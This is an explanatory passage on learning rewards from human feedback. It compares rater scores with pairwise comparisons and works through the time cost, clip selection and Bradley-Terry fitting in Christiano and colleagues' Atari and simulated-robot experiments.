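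A shift in a rater's scale can mislead a program that pools scores from different days. Suppose a rater gives the shuffle 4 and the stride 6 on Monday, but is stricter on Friday and gives them 1 and 3. If the program has only Monday's score for the shuffle and Friday's for the stride, it learns to shuffle because 4 is higher than 3. If the rater instead compares the two clips at one sitting, the change in strictness cancels, and she picks the stride on either day because it is ahead by 2 points. The difference between a generous rater and a severe one cancels in the same way. But if she compares Friday's clip with her memory of how much she liked a clip on Monday, the change in strictness can affect her choice.

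The praise that fades as an agent improves can also be a shift of this kind. If feedback resembles the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), as MacGlashan and colleagues propose, then V(s) cancels for two actions a and b in the same state:

[Q(s, a) − V(s)] − [Q(s, b) − V(s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

If a step is worth 2 and a shuffle is worth 1, the step is ahead by 1 whether the robot usually shuffles or strides. Comparing the two actions cancels V(s), the expected value of the robot's usual behavior from state s. The cancellation is exact only when both actions start from the same state, and clips can start from different states, where V(s) differs.

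A shift of standard is a change in what the rater counts as good. Suppose the shuffle scores 2 for speed and 8 for steadiness, while the stride scores 7 for speed and 4 for steadiness. On Monday the rater gives steadiness three times the weight of speed. The shuffle then averages 6.5 and the stride 4.75, so she picks the shuffle. By Friday she has grown used to robots that stay upright and gives speed three times the weight of steadiness. The shuffle now averages 3.5 and the stride 6.25, so she picks the stride.

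Comparisons do not remove this change, because her ranking of the two clips has reversed. If a program pools equal numbers of her choices from the two days, the choices contradict each other and the clips get about equal fitted values, which do not match her opinion on either day. Two raters who want different things cause the same problem, however carefully each compares.

A changed score for a single clip does not show whether the rater is scoring everything differently or now prefers different behavior. In the virtual dog experiment, the workers who punished a step that another group praised may have been marking everything down, or they may have come to care more about taking the shortest route. To tell which, the researchers would have had to ask both groups to judge the same two walks and check whether the groups ranked them differently.

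A program can also correct some shifts of scale after the scores are collected. It usually subtracts each rater's average from her scores and divides the results by the scores' standard deviation. Scores of 4 and 6 from a generous rater and of 1 and 3 from a severe one both become −1 and 1. This assumes that the two raters saw equally good clips. Standardising each day's scores separately while the robot was improving would remove the improvement along with any change in the raters' strictness.

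### Translations, where scores did as well

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested both scores and pairwise comparisons on machine translations. The study used 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations of similar length but different quality. Sixteen raters scored each of the 800 translations separately from 1 to 5. Another 14 chose the better translation in each pair or said they had no preference. All the raters were university students fluent in both languages. Some items appeared twice to check whether each rater judged them the same way both times.

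They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Measure of agreement | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters, raw | 0.2308 | 0.2385 |
| Between raters, after standardising each rater's scores | 0.2820 | – |
| Between raters, after dropping inconsistent raters | 0.5059 (8 raters left) | 0.3912 (5 raters left) |
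| Between raters, after dropping disputed translations | 0.3236 | 0.3519 |
| Of each rater with herself, on average | 0.4014 | 0.5085 |

Raw agreement between raters was almost the same for scores and comparisons. Raters who made comparisons were more consistent with themselves, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Standardising the scores significantly improved agreement, which suggests that some raters favoured one end of the scale. But agreement on the standardised scores was not significantly higher than agreement on the comparisons.

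Scores benefited more from dropping inconsistent raters than from dropping translations that people disagreed about, because several people had scored very inconsistently. The reverse was true for comparisons. Raters said the hardest pairs to judge were those in which the translations were similar or similarly bad. Even careful raters can disagree about which translation in such a pair is better, whereas with scores they can mark both as poor by giving each a 2.

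*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) later drew a stronger conclusion, that the common belief that comparisons are easier to judge proved false for translation. It cites agreement of 0.51 for scores and 0.39 for comparisons. Those figures exclude inconsistent raters, with a different cutoff for each method. Before the exclusions, agreement was tied, and the raters found comparing slightly easier, giving it 5.69 on a scale where 10 meant very easy, against 4.8 for scoring. The paper has better support for its point that earlier researchers had recommended comparisons for training language systems without measuring how reliable they were.

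Scores had a clearer advantage when a program learned from them. Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model to predict the standardised scores and another to predict the choices. They measured how each model's rewards correlated with the number of edits needed to turn a translation into a human one. Better translations need fewer edits, so a more negative correlation is better. The correlation was −0.22 for the model trained on scores and −0.13 for the one trained on comparisons.

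A likely reason for this gap is that 800 translations provide 800 scores but only 400 choices, and each score carries more information. The information argument implies such a gap when the two kinds of judgement are about equally reliable. Inconsistent raters cannot be the main reason, because the gap remained when the researchers replaced the raters with a program that measured each translation's similarity to a human translation. The correlations were then −0.26 for scores and −0.13 for comparisons.

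The researchers then used the reward models to improve a translation system by reinforcement learning. They measured the result with BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. The system started at 27.0 and reached 28.1 with the reward model trained on scores and 27.8 with the one trained on comparisons. People judged the translations only once, in advance, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind of judgement remains reliable while an agent is changing.

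### Paintings, where comparisons did better

In both of these studies, different people gave the scores and the comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked the same experts to do both. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, judged 150 Chinese paintings. Each expert scored every painting in their genre from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as brush technique and composition. They also compared pairs of paintings on each quality, with ties allowed.

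The researchers turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking and measured how well the five experts' rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality, and the gap tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

Each expert had made 612 comparisons for every quality but only 50 scores, so errors had more chance to average out in the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage of comparisons remained when they equalised the number of judgements, and they attribute it to differences in how experts use the scale. But their measure uses only the order of the paintings, so a constant difference between a generous expert and a severe one can't explain the remaining advantage. An expert's standards may instead have drifted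 during scoring, or the expert may have judged single paintings less precisely or given many paintings the same score because the scale had only five scores.

The translation and painting studies also measured different kinds of agreement. Each translation was compared with only one other, so Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement on single choices. Each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per expert, and a program combined these into a ranking before agreement was measured. That is closer to how a reward model combines many choices. Zhao and colleagues also cite machine translation research by Song and colleagues, who found higher agreement when people judged translations side by side than when they marked errors in one at a time. Scoring may therefore not always produce higher agreement than comparison for translation.

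Zhao and colleagues still needed scores to place the paintings on a common scale. They used two formulas to convert comparisons into values from 1 to 5. The two sets of values differed by 0.157 on average when a few paintings whose scores the experts agreed on served as fixed points, and by 0.282 without them. Comparisons within a genre also could not show whether the best landscape was better than the best figure painting.

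In another test, reported in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged image captions. They agreed with each other more when comparing captions than when scoring them, but comparing was not significantly faster, because they had to read twice as much text.

Researchers have also begun to repeat the test with language models as judges. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) used two models to judge six pieces of advice for each of 300 situations. On the two qualities that the researchers most wanted to measure, the models' judgements correlated at 0.71 when they compared answers and 0.36 when they scored them separately. At those levels, reaching a correlation of 0.8 would take about seven scores per answer, or 1.6 comparisons. Separate scores were more reliable for overall quality, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.78. These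 figures are limited evidence of how people use a scale, but they suggest that the better method can depend on which quality is being judged, even with the same judges and answers.

### If comparisons are biased too

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, asked whether theory could explain the success of comparisons. They studied a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which an action earns its reward at once and doesn't affect later states. A program must use a fixed set of human judgements to choose the best action in each state.

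In their model, an action with true reward r receives an average score of h(r), where h is a fixed function that always increases with r. The rater may squeeze or stretch the scale, but on average she never scores a worse action above a better one, so the model rules out shifts in her standard.

Ji and colleagues' main example is h(r) = r², with rewards between 0 and 1. Two poor actions worth 0.2 and 0.3 receive average scores of 0.04 and 0.09, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05. Two good actions worth 0.8 and 0.9 receive 0.64 and 0.81, so their gap grows from 0.1 to 0.17. Ji and colleagues describe this as a rater with extreme tastes who marks bad things down and good things up. The formula doesn't quite match that description, since r² is never above r in this range, but it does exaggerate differences between good actions and shrink those between bad ones.

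Ji and colleagues prove that this bias can slow learning. In the worst case, the reward lost by choosing imperfect actions shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of scores, so halving the loss takes 16 times as many scores. For comparisons, they assume that a person's choices depend on the true rewards, without bias. The loss then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. But this guarantee includes a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. With ten states and ten actions, the factor is about 22,000, so the faster rate may help only with a very large dataset.

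Random errors in scores can cause a worse failure. A cautious program subtracts a penalty from the average score of any action that people have rarely scored, because that average may be high by luck. Ji and colleagues show that if large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, a penalty based only on the size of typical errors can be too small. The program may then keep choosing a bad action that received one lucky score, and in some problems a larger dataset never fixes this. Giving the program the full distribution of errors can prevent the failure, but a programmer would rarely know that distribution for human raters.

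These results favour comparisons largely because Ji and colleagues assumed that scores are biased and comparisons are not, so they also worked out what happens if the same bias affects both. They used the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two values into a probability of choosing one over the other. A person whose biased values for the two poor actions are 0.04 and 0.09 picks the better action 51.2% of the time, compared with 52.5% without the bias. Telling the two actions apart then takes about four times as many comparisons.

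For two actions and equally biased judgements, they prove that

(scores needed) / (comparisons needed) < 0.25σ²

where σ² measures the random error in the scores. Scores therefore need fewer judgements whenever σ² is 4 or less. Since average scores lie between 0 and 1, a σ² of 4 would mean typical errors twice as large as the whole scale, so scores win in almost any realistic case.

The result is less fair to comparisons than it looks, because the model also fixes how noisy they are. When values lie between 0 and 1, this version of the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a person will pick the best possible action over the worst only 73% of the time. A rater who watches one robot walk and another fall over would surely do better. If her comparisons are less noisy than the model assumes, she needs fewer of them, and the advantage of scores shrinks or disappears.

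Ji and colleagues conclude from the practical success of comparisons that human comparisons probably contain less bias and random error than scores. Their theory can't establish this, because the systems that succeeded with comparisons also differed from earlier ones in other ways. The experiments of Shah and colleagues are more direct evidence that comparisons can be less noisy, although they used circles and photographs. The argument that comparisons reduce bias is strongest when a rater's bias raises or lowers the scores of both clips by the same amount, because it then cancels out regardless of what the clips show.

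## The cost of a trainer's attention

A person needs a few seconds to judge a piece of behaviour, whether she scores it or compares it with another. The time she spends training an agent therefore depends mainly on how many judgements it needs. A TAMER agent learned to play Tetris in a few games, so one person could watch them all. A deep network usually needs far more experience, because it starts with random settings and has to learn both what the pixels on the screen mean and how to act on them. Warnell and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning takes tens of millions of video frames to find good strategies for Atari games. Christiano and colleagues call direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" over so many hours of play.

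Whether a trainer has to watch all those hours depends on how the program uses her judgements. COACH, the algorithm of MacGlashan and colleagues, uses each live score to adjust the policy directly, so the agent stops learning when the trainer leaves. Christiano and colleagues consider this infeasible for Atari games and think it would take too much human time even for their simplest tasks. If the program instead uses her judgements to train a reward model, the agent can keep practising while she is away.

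To keep improving through hundreds of unsupervised hours, an agent needs both a stored model and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that searches for behaviour with a high total predicted reward. Deep TAMER has a stored model, but its agent stopped improving in the maze once the observer left.

The alternative is to use a method that learns from less experience. Warnell and colleagues report that Deep TAMER learned its bowling game in a few thousand steps, compared with about 10 million for Christiano and colleagues' method. They also note that the comparison method needs a simulator running in the background while people give feedback, which may not be possible with a physical robot.

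### One Atari run in hours and dollars

Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 50 million steps each. The agent acts once every four video frames, which is 15 times a second at the game's normal speed. The whole run therefore contains

50,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 3.3 million seconds ≈ 926 hours

of play. A trainer who watched it all for eight hours a day would need 116 days. The computer needed about one day, because it played 16 games at once, each at more than twice the normal speed. Live scoring would have forced it to slow down to a pace that a person could follow.

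Instead, raters answered about 5,500 comparisons, taking 3 to 5 seconds over the average one:

5,500 × 3 seconds ≈ 4.6 hours
5,500 × 5 seconds ≈ 7.6 hours

Christiano and colleagues report that no experiment took more than five hours of human time, so each Atari answer probably took closer to 3 seconds than 5. Even at 5 seconds each, the comparisons would take less than a hundredth of the time needed to watch everything.

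The paper also estimates the cost of a run with 5,000 comparisons. Five hours of work at the American minimum wage cost about $36, not counting the researchers' own time or the five minutes they asked contractors to spend playing the game first. At the same wage, 926 hours of watching would cost about $6,700. Renting a computer with one graphics processor for a day cost about $25, so halving the number of comparisons would have saved about $18 out of $61. Christiano and colleagues concluded that there was little left to gain from using fewer comparisons, since computing already cost about as much as feedback.

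"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes the overall reduction in human interaction as roughly a thousandfold. Counted in hours, the reduction is between 120-fold and 200-fold. Counted in judgments, it is about 9,000-fold if a live trainer would have had to judge each of the 50 million steps separately.

Simpler tasks took less of the trainer's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the same research, describes how a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. These took a person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, but the robot trained on it moved less elegantly.

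### Judging a small sample, and judging it later

Each Atari clip contains 25 steps, so 5,500 pairs show the rater 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the run. The two clips in a pair last 3.3 seconds in total, about as long as she takes to answer. She therefore watches footage no faster than a live trainer would, and five hours of comparing covers about five hours of play. Nearly all of the time saved comes from leaving the other 99% of the play unwatched.

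A live trainer could also watch five of the 926 hours and use a reward model to score the rest, but she would see long continuous stretches in which each second looks much like the one before. With recordings, the program can take short clips from all 16 games and every stage of training, so the same five hours cover a wider range of behaviour.

Recordings also let raters choose when to work. In a follow-up on nine Atari games, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), people made a batch of comparisons about every six hours while the agent kept training. The largest schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them at the start, which leaves about 150 for each later batch. At the study's rate of 750 comparisons an hour, each of those batches would take 12 minutes.

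### Asking less often

Early in training the reward model knows almost nothing, and the agent's behaviour changes quickly. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked most of their questions early. In the Atari games they collected 500 comparisons before training began, and then asked at a rate roughly proportional to

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

where T is the number of steps so far. They lowered the rate every five million steps, so it had halved after five million and fallen to a tenth after 45 million. If the other 5,000 comparisons followed this schedule exactly, about 1,700 came in the first tenth of the run and 170 in the last. Asking at the initial rate throughout would have taken about 17,000 comparisons, or 14 to 24 hours of work.

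Researchers could not save more of the raters' time by collecting all the comparisons at the start, because the agent later reaches situations that the early clips do not show. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that when this was tried with Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played the same rally over and over. Raters do not have to watch the whole run, but someone has to compare new clips as training continues.

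In practice the contractors did not keep to the schedule. They signed up for slots and answered at an uneven rate, which may have concentrated their judgements on a few kinds of situation. In Atari games, human answers often worked about as well as 40% fewer answers from a synthetic oracle, a program that answers from the game's true score. Christiano and colleagues list the uneven rate as a possible reason, along with mistakes and disagreement between contractors.

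### Choosing which clips to ask about

A program can also try to ask the rater more informative questions. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each model predict the rater's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the models give the left clip a 90%, 85% and 95% chance of being chosen, the rater will probably choose it and the models will learn little. If they give it 90%, 50% and 10%, either choice will contradict at least one model's prediction.

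Choosing the pairs on which the models disagreed most did not reliably help, and in some tasks the agent did worse than with random pairs. Christiano and colleagues call this rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose questions by the expected value of the answer, as Akrour's group had done. The rule may have failed partly because models can disagree most about odd or ambiguous clips, which may be hard to judge and have little to do with the task. Ibarz and colleagues found that using three models slowed down training and was no better than random choice, so they went back to one model and random pairs.

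Akrour and colleagues tested their more careful rule in 2012 on an artificial problem, in which the program had to find the best of 1,000 points by asking for comparisons. As the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100, random questions eventually worked as well as the ones the rule chose.

Later results are mixed too. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that choosing questions by disagreement helped in some simulated robot tasks, particularly opening a drawer, and made no difference in others. For *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people each answered 100 questions about an agent in a maze. Random questions did slightly better than chosen ones when the program could use only 15 answers from one person's 100, but slightly worse when it could pick from all 600. The paper's explanation is that selection needs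 a large pool. In its main experiments, where the pool was far larger, choosing by disagreement consistently did better than random choice.

That may be why researchers still try to choose informative pairs. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) selects them by disagreement throughout, on the grounds that this reliably gave the best policies in an earlier comparison of methods. *SENIOR* (2025) still treats the choice of pairs as essential and proposes another way to make it. But there is no good evidence that choosing informative pairs accounts for much of the time saved in 2017.

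Giving the program a better start has saved even more of the trainer's time. The method in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* first trains its reward model on related tasks, then matches PEBBLE, an earlier comparison method, with a twentieth of the feedback. Ibarz and colleagues began with demonstrations by an expert game tester. They considered comparisons an inefficient use of a person's time, because an hour of them yields only a few hundred bits of information. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance.

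The effect was larger in Q\*bert, where an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons beat one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A synthetic oracle made the comparisons, but a person making 750 an hour would have needed about 1.5 hours for the smaller set and 9 for the larger. The demonstrations took about 1.4 hours to play. In Enduro, a driving game, demonstrations hurt performance because the expert played rather badly.

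### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues found in early experiments that cutting clips below one or two seconds did not significantly reduce the time raters took per answer, because raters needed a while just to work out what was happening in a short clip. With longer clips, the time to answer grew roughly in proportion to the length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this proportion held, which were 1.5 seconds for the simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for the Atari games.

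Suppose a rater needs 3 seconds to judge any pair of clips up to 1.5 seconds long, and proportionately longer for longer clips. In an hour she can judge 1,200 pairs of half-second clips or 1,200 pairs of 1.5-second clips. The 1.5-second clips are better, because she sees three times as much for the same effort. She could also judge 300 pairs of six-second clips, but this is worthwhile only if the reward model learns four times as much from each answer as it would from a 1.5-second pair.

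Christiano and colleagues found longer clips significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. A longer clip gives the rater context and is more likely to contain something worth judging. In a single frame of a walking robot, a step and the beginning of a fall can look alike. Longer clips are less helpful per frame because the rater still gives only one answer, which the program has to divide among more frames.

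The researchers tested the other extreme on the simulated robots by having a synthetic oracle compare single steps instead of clips. With 700 answers in each case, the results differed greatly, and they estimate that single steps would have needed significantly more comparisons to do as well as clips.

Clips of one or two seconds don't suit every task. With human raters, the agent never learned to finish the first level of Q\*bert, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game are confusing. Longer clips would have taken raters more time to compare, but their answers might have been more useful.

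### The price of judging whole runs

Akrour's group used whole runs as demonstrations. In one of the 2012 test problems, an underpowered car had to reach the top of a hill, and a single run could last 1,000 steps. At 15 steps a second, that is over a minute of footage, 40 times the length of an Atari clip. The expert has to watch most of it because the car may succeed only at the end.

Christiano and colleagues estimate that whole runs take about ten times as much human time per comparison as their clips. Nobody's time was measured in the 2012 experiments, because a program played the expert. The ratio would also vary with the task. In the other test problem, which simulated a year of cancer treatment in 12 monthly steps, an expert could judge a run at a glance from the size of the tumour and the toxicity at the end.

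The earlier method had people compare whole runs, but it took no more of their time overall because it needed only a couple of dozen comparisons. It could learn from so few because it described each run by the share of time the agent spent in various kinds of situation, and fitted one weight to each kind. In the first version of their paper, Christiano and colleagues write that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, but used less than ten times as much human time. The extra comparisons let them train a reward model from raw pixels, on much harder tasks.

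Long runs may also make answers less reliable. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) acknowledge that their 2012 method required experts to watch long demonstrations, which made ranking errors more likely. They write that the short runs used by Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem but required someone to know in advance which starting states were worth looking at. Clips cut from the agent's own practice don't require this knowledge, because the agent's behavior determines which states they show.

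### What comparisons saved and what the reward model saved

None of these savings requires comparisons. A rater could watch the same short recordings and score them one at a time. The program could fit several reward models to her scores, request scores less often as training went on, and pick the clips for which the models predicted different scores. Reward models fitted to scores can supply rewards for the other 99% of the run just as well as those fitted to choices.

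The 5,500 Atari pairs contain 11,000 clips. The revised timings of Shah and colleagues suggest that scoring one item may take about as long as comparing two. If each score takes 3 to 5 seconds, scoring every clip would take 9 to 15 hours, which is twice as long as comparing them in pairs but still 60 to 100 times less than watching the whole run. The rater might not need to score every clip, since a score can carry more information than a choice.

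So the reward model and recorded clips account for most of the fall from 926 hours to about five. How much comparisons added depends on how many scores it would take to train an equally good agent. In one relevant experiment, Christiano and colleagues replaced the choices with each clip's true total reward, supplied by a synthetic oracle, and fitted the reward model to those numbers. In the Atari games, the two methods gave significantly different results, but neither was consistently better. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better.

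"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" attributes the advantage of comparisons on the robot tasks to the wide variation in reward size, which made exact totals hard to predict. Predicting choices is easier because the model only has to get the difference between two clips roughly right. In the Atari games, the researchers avoided the problem by reducing every reward to little more than its sign. They could not do this with the robots, where the size of a reward matters. Since the oracle's scores contained no errors, the advantage of comparisons came from the fitting, and a better way of fitting scores might have reduced it.

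Comparisons may save the most time because people are not exact raters. Christiano and colleagues chose them mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. If scores are noisier, a rater has to give more of them. But the researchers did not publish a measurement of this or train an agent on human scores of the same clips, so their experiments don't show how many hours the comparisons themselves saved.

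## Fitting a reward function to comparisons of clips

People who compare two clips choose one without scoring either, so Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model that predicts the choice from each clip's total reward. They kept refitting the model as the agent's behaviour changed.

### Acting, judging and refitting in parallel

The program trains two neural networks, the policy and the reward model, through three processes that run at the same time. The first runs the agent, uses the reward model to give each step a reward, and adjusts the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The second cuts pairs of clips from recordings of this behaviour and shows them to a rater, who can answer that the left or the right clip is better, that they are tied, or that she can't tell. The third stores her answers and refits the reward model to them.

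The processes run in parallel, so the agent keeps practising with the current reward model while the rater is deciding. The reward for the same step can therefore change during training. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the probability of each action, because these had worked well with changing rewards before. Ibarz and colleagues later used a deep Q-network, which learns from a store of past steps. Their program recalculated the reward of each stored step whenever it reused it, so the agent did not learn from outdated rewards.

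The first clips came from an agent that acted at random. In the Atari games, the program trained the reward model on comparisons of these clips before the agent began to learn, to reduce the risk that the agent would settle irreversibly into a bad policy. It later fitted the model only to the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that those of new behaviour would carry enough weight.

The researchers also had to hide clues about the task. The Atari reward model takes in the last four frames of the game and outputs one number, so it could have learned to read the score on the screen if they hadn't covered it with a black box. They also removed the signals that a game had ended or that a robot had fallen, because the agent could have learned something from them about what to avoid.

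Contractors made most of the human comparisons, using a short description of each task and a rule for judging it. For the two-legged walker, the better clip was the one in which the robot's centre moved further to the right or, if the distances were roughly equal, the one in which the centre was higher. For the Atari games, contractors had to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip. Such exact rules probably made their answers more consistent, apart from any advantage of comparing over scoring.

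### From a choice to a loss

To predict a choice, the program adds up the reward model's outputs over the steps of each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the rater prefers clip 1 is

P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with a clip's total reward as its hidden value. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, just as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. If the walking robot's stride has a predicted total of 2 and its shuffle a total of 1, the stride's probability is 0.731. Equal totals would give 0.5, and a difference of 10 would give more than 0.9999.

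No rater is that reliable, since she can press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. Half of those would favour the stride by chance, so its probability becomes

0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708

The program measures how badly the model predicts the stored answers with the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

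loss = −(μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂)

μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the rater chose clip 1, and the reverse if she chose clip 2. Both are 0.5 for a tie, and the program discards pairs she could not judge. Fitting the model means changing the network's weights to reduce the sum of these losses over the stored pairs.

If the rater picks the stride, as the model predicts, the loss is −ln 0.708, or about 0.345. If she picks the shuffle, it is −ln 0.292, or about 1.231. Picking the shuffle also changes the model more, because the gradient of the loss with respect to each total is about 2.4 times as large. A tie gives a loss of 0.788, which the program can reduce to 0.693 by making the totals equal.

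The allowance for random answers matters most when the model strongly predicts one choice and the rater makes the other. Suppose the totals differ by 10 and the rater chooses the clip with the lower one. Without the allowance, the loss would be about 10 and the answer would push the totals as hard as any answer can. With it, the loss is about 3 and the push is close to zero, because the program treats the answer as a probable mistake. This protects the model from occasional mistakes, but it also means that corrections have little effect when the model's strong prediction is wrong.

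### Rewards for single steps

The rater judges a whole clip, while the agent needs a reward for every step. A single comparison doesn't show which steps mattered, so it pushes the predicted reward of every step in the chosen clip up by the same amount, and that of every step in the other clip down. The model can learn to assign different rewards to different steps only because it applies the same function to every clip and similar steps appear in different combinations.

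Suppose each clip has two steps. The rater prefers a stride followed by a shuffle to two shuffles, which implies that a stride deserves more reward than a shuffle. She also prefers two shuffles to a stride followed by a fall. Since the second clip lost despite containing a stride, a fall must deserve less than a shuffle. Rewards of 1 for a stride, 0 for a shuffle and −2 for a fall fit both preferences, although she never judged a fall by itself.

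Real clips are much harder to separate. They have up to 60 steps, and the network has to recognise similar steps from pixels or joint angles. With a few thousand answers, it could also memorise the clips without learning anything general. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the answers from each of their three reward models. They penalised large network weights and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on these unseen answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the answers used for fitting.

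Steps that usually come just before something good can also get a high reward, because they often appear in the preferred clip. This can help the agent by giving it earlier feedback. For example, a robot rewarded for leaning forward before it strides gets a signal that it is making progress before it completes the stride. Researchers call such helpful intermediate rewards shaping.

### Why the zero point is arbitrary

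Comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine the zero point of the reward. For example, adding 5 to the reward for every step adds 125 to the total of every 25-step clip, so the predicted choices and the loss stay the same.

Adding the same constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best if a task can end early. If a robot's run stops when it falls, subtracting 5 from every step can reward it for falling quickly. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.99, adding 5 to every step adds 500 to the value of every policy and leaves their order unchanged. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings, although the only reason they gave was that such endings leak information.

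The scale of the rewards is less arbitrary than their zero point. Doubling the totals of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the formula's probability from 0.731 to 0.881, so some scales fit the rater's answers better than others. But the scale depends on how predictable the rater is. A rater who always picks the stride produces a larger fitted difference than one who sometimes hesitates, even if both think the stride is only slightly better.

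The program therefore rescales the model's outputs to an average of zero and a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. This is partly because the learning algorithm adds a small bonus for trying varied actions, which dominates the rewards if they are too small and has no effect if they are too large. Ibarz and colleagues chose their standard deviation by experiment and describe deep reinforcement learning as very sensitive to it.

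### What the agents learned

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The agents never received the true reward, but the researchers used it to measure performance. For comparison, they trained a second set of agents directly on the true reward and a third on answers from a synthetic oracle.

People made 700 comparisons for each robot task, which was enough for the method to nearly match training on the true reward, although progress was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they did significantly better. The researchers attribute this to their instructions, which asked contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The true reward contained a similar but less useful bonus.

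The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 answers from the oracle, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Q\*bert they learned more slowly but eventually came close to it, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they improved but didn't match it. With 5,500 human answers, agents mostly did about as well as with the oracle or slightly worse.

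Q\*bert was the clearest failure, since the agent trained on human answers never completed the first level. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's account of the research, says that the method "failed to work at all" in Q\*bert and Breakout. In Enduro, the agent trained on human answers did better than the one trained on the true score. Random play rarely overtakes another car, so the agent trained on the true score hardly ever found the behaviour that earned points, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

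The human result for each of the 15 tasks comes from a single run. One of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the robot tasks. The oracle results are averages of five runs for the robot tasks and three for Atari. Since deep reinforcement learning can give quite different results when repeated, a small gap between the human run and the oracle's average is weak evidence of how good the human answers were.

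The choice of learning algorithm could matter more than the source of the comparisons. When Ibarz and colleagues replaced the policy gradient method with a deep Q-network, still using comparisons from an oracle, the Enduro score rose from 0 to about 1,600 and the Breakout score from 20 to about 100. The BeamRider score fell from 10,000 to 3,000. They also used somewhat more comparisons, but that can hardly explain changes in opposite directions.

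Comparisons are most useful when no true reward is available. Besides the robot that learned backflips from 900 comparisons, Christiano and colleagues used 800 to train another, called Half-Cheetah, to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers made these comparisons themselves. They could assess the results only by watching, so the demonstrations show that the method can teach a new behaviour but not how reliably.

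### When a fitted reward beats the true one

On the robot tasks, agents trained on 1,400 of the oracle's comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is surprising, because the oracle's answers contain only information about that reward. A reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues thought agents trained on comparisons should do strictly worse and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

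The researchers' main explanation is that the fitted reward was better shaped, since the model gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to high reward. In the published version, Christiano and colleagues add that the bonus for varied actions or subtle changes in the scale of the rewards may be responsible. Neither depends on comparisons, so a reward model fitted to scores might have benefited from them too.

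Another reviewer suspected that people judge a clip by how promising the agent's position is as well as by the reward the agent has earned. This could help explain the human results on Ant and Enduro, but not why the oracle's comparisons did so well, because the oracle only adds up the reward in each clip.

The same reviewer asked how closely the fitted reward matched the true one. Ibarz and colleagues later compared the two over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. In Q\*bert, the reward fitted to human answers did not reflect small differences within 25 steps, such as whether the agent had coloured one tile or two, but it matched the true score well over 1,000 steps. Because these agents also learned from demonstrations, the result doesn't explain the 2017 failure, but it suggests that people can miss fine distinctions and still provide a useful reward.

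### Comparisons against exact scores

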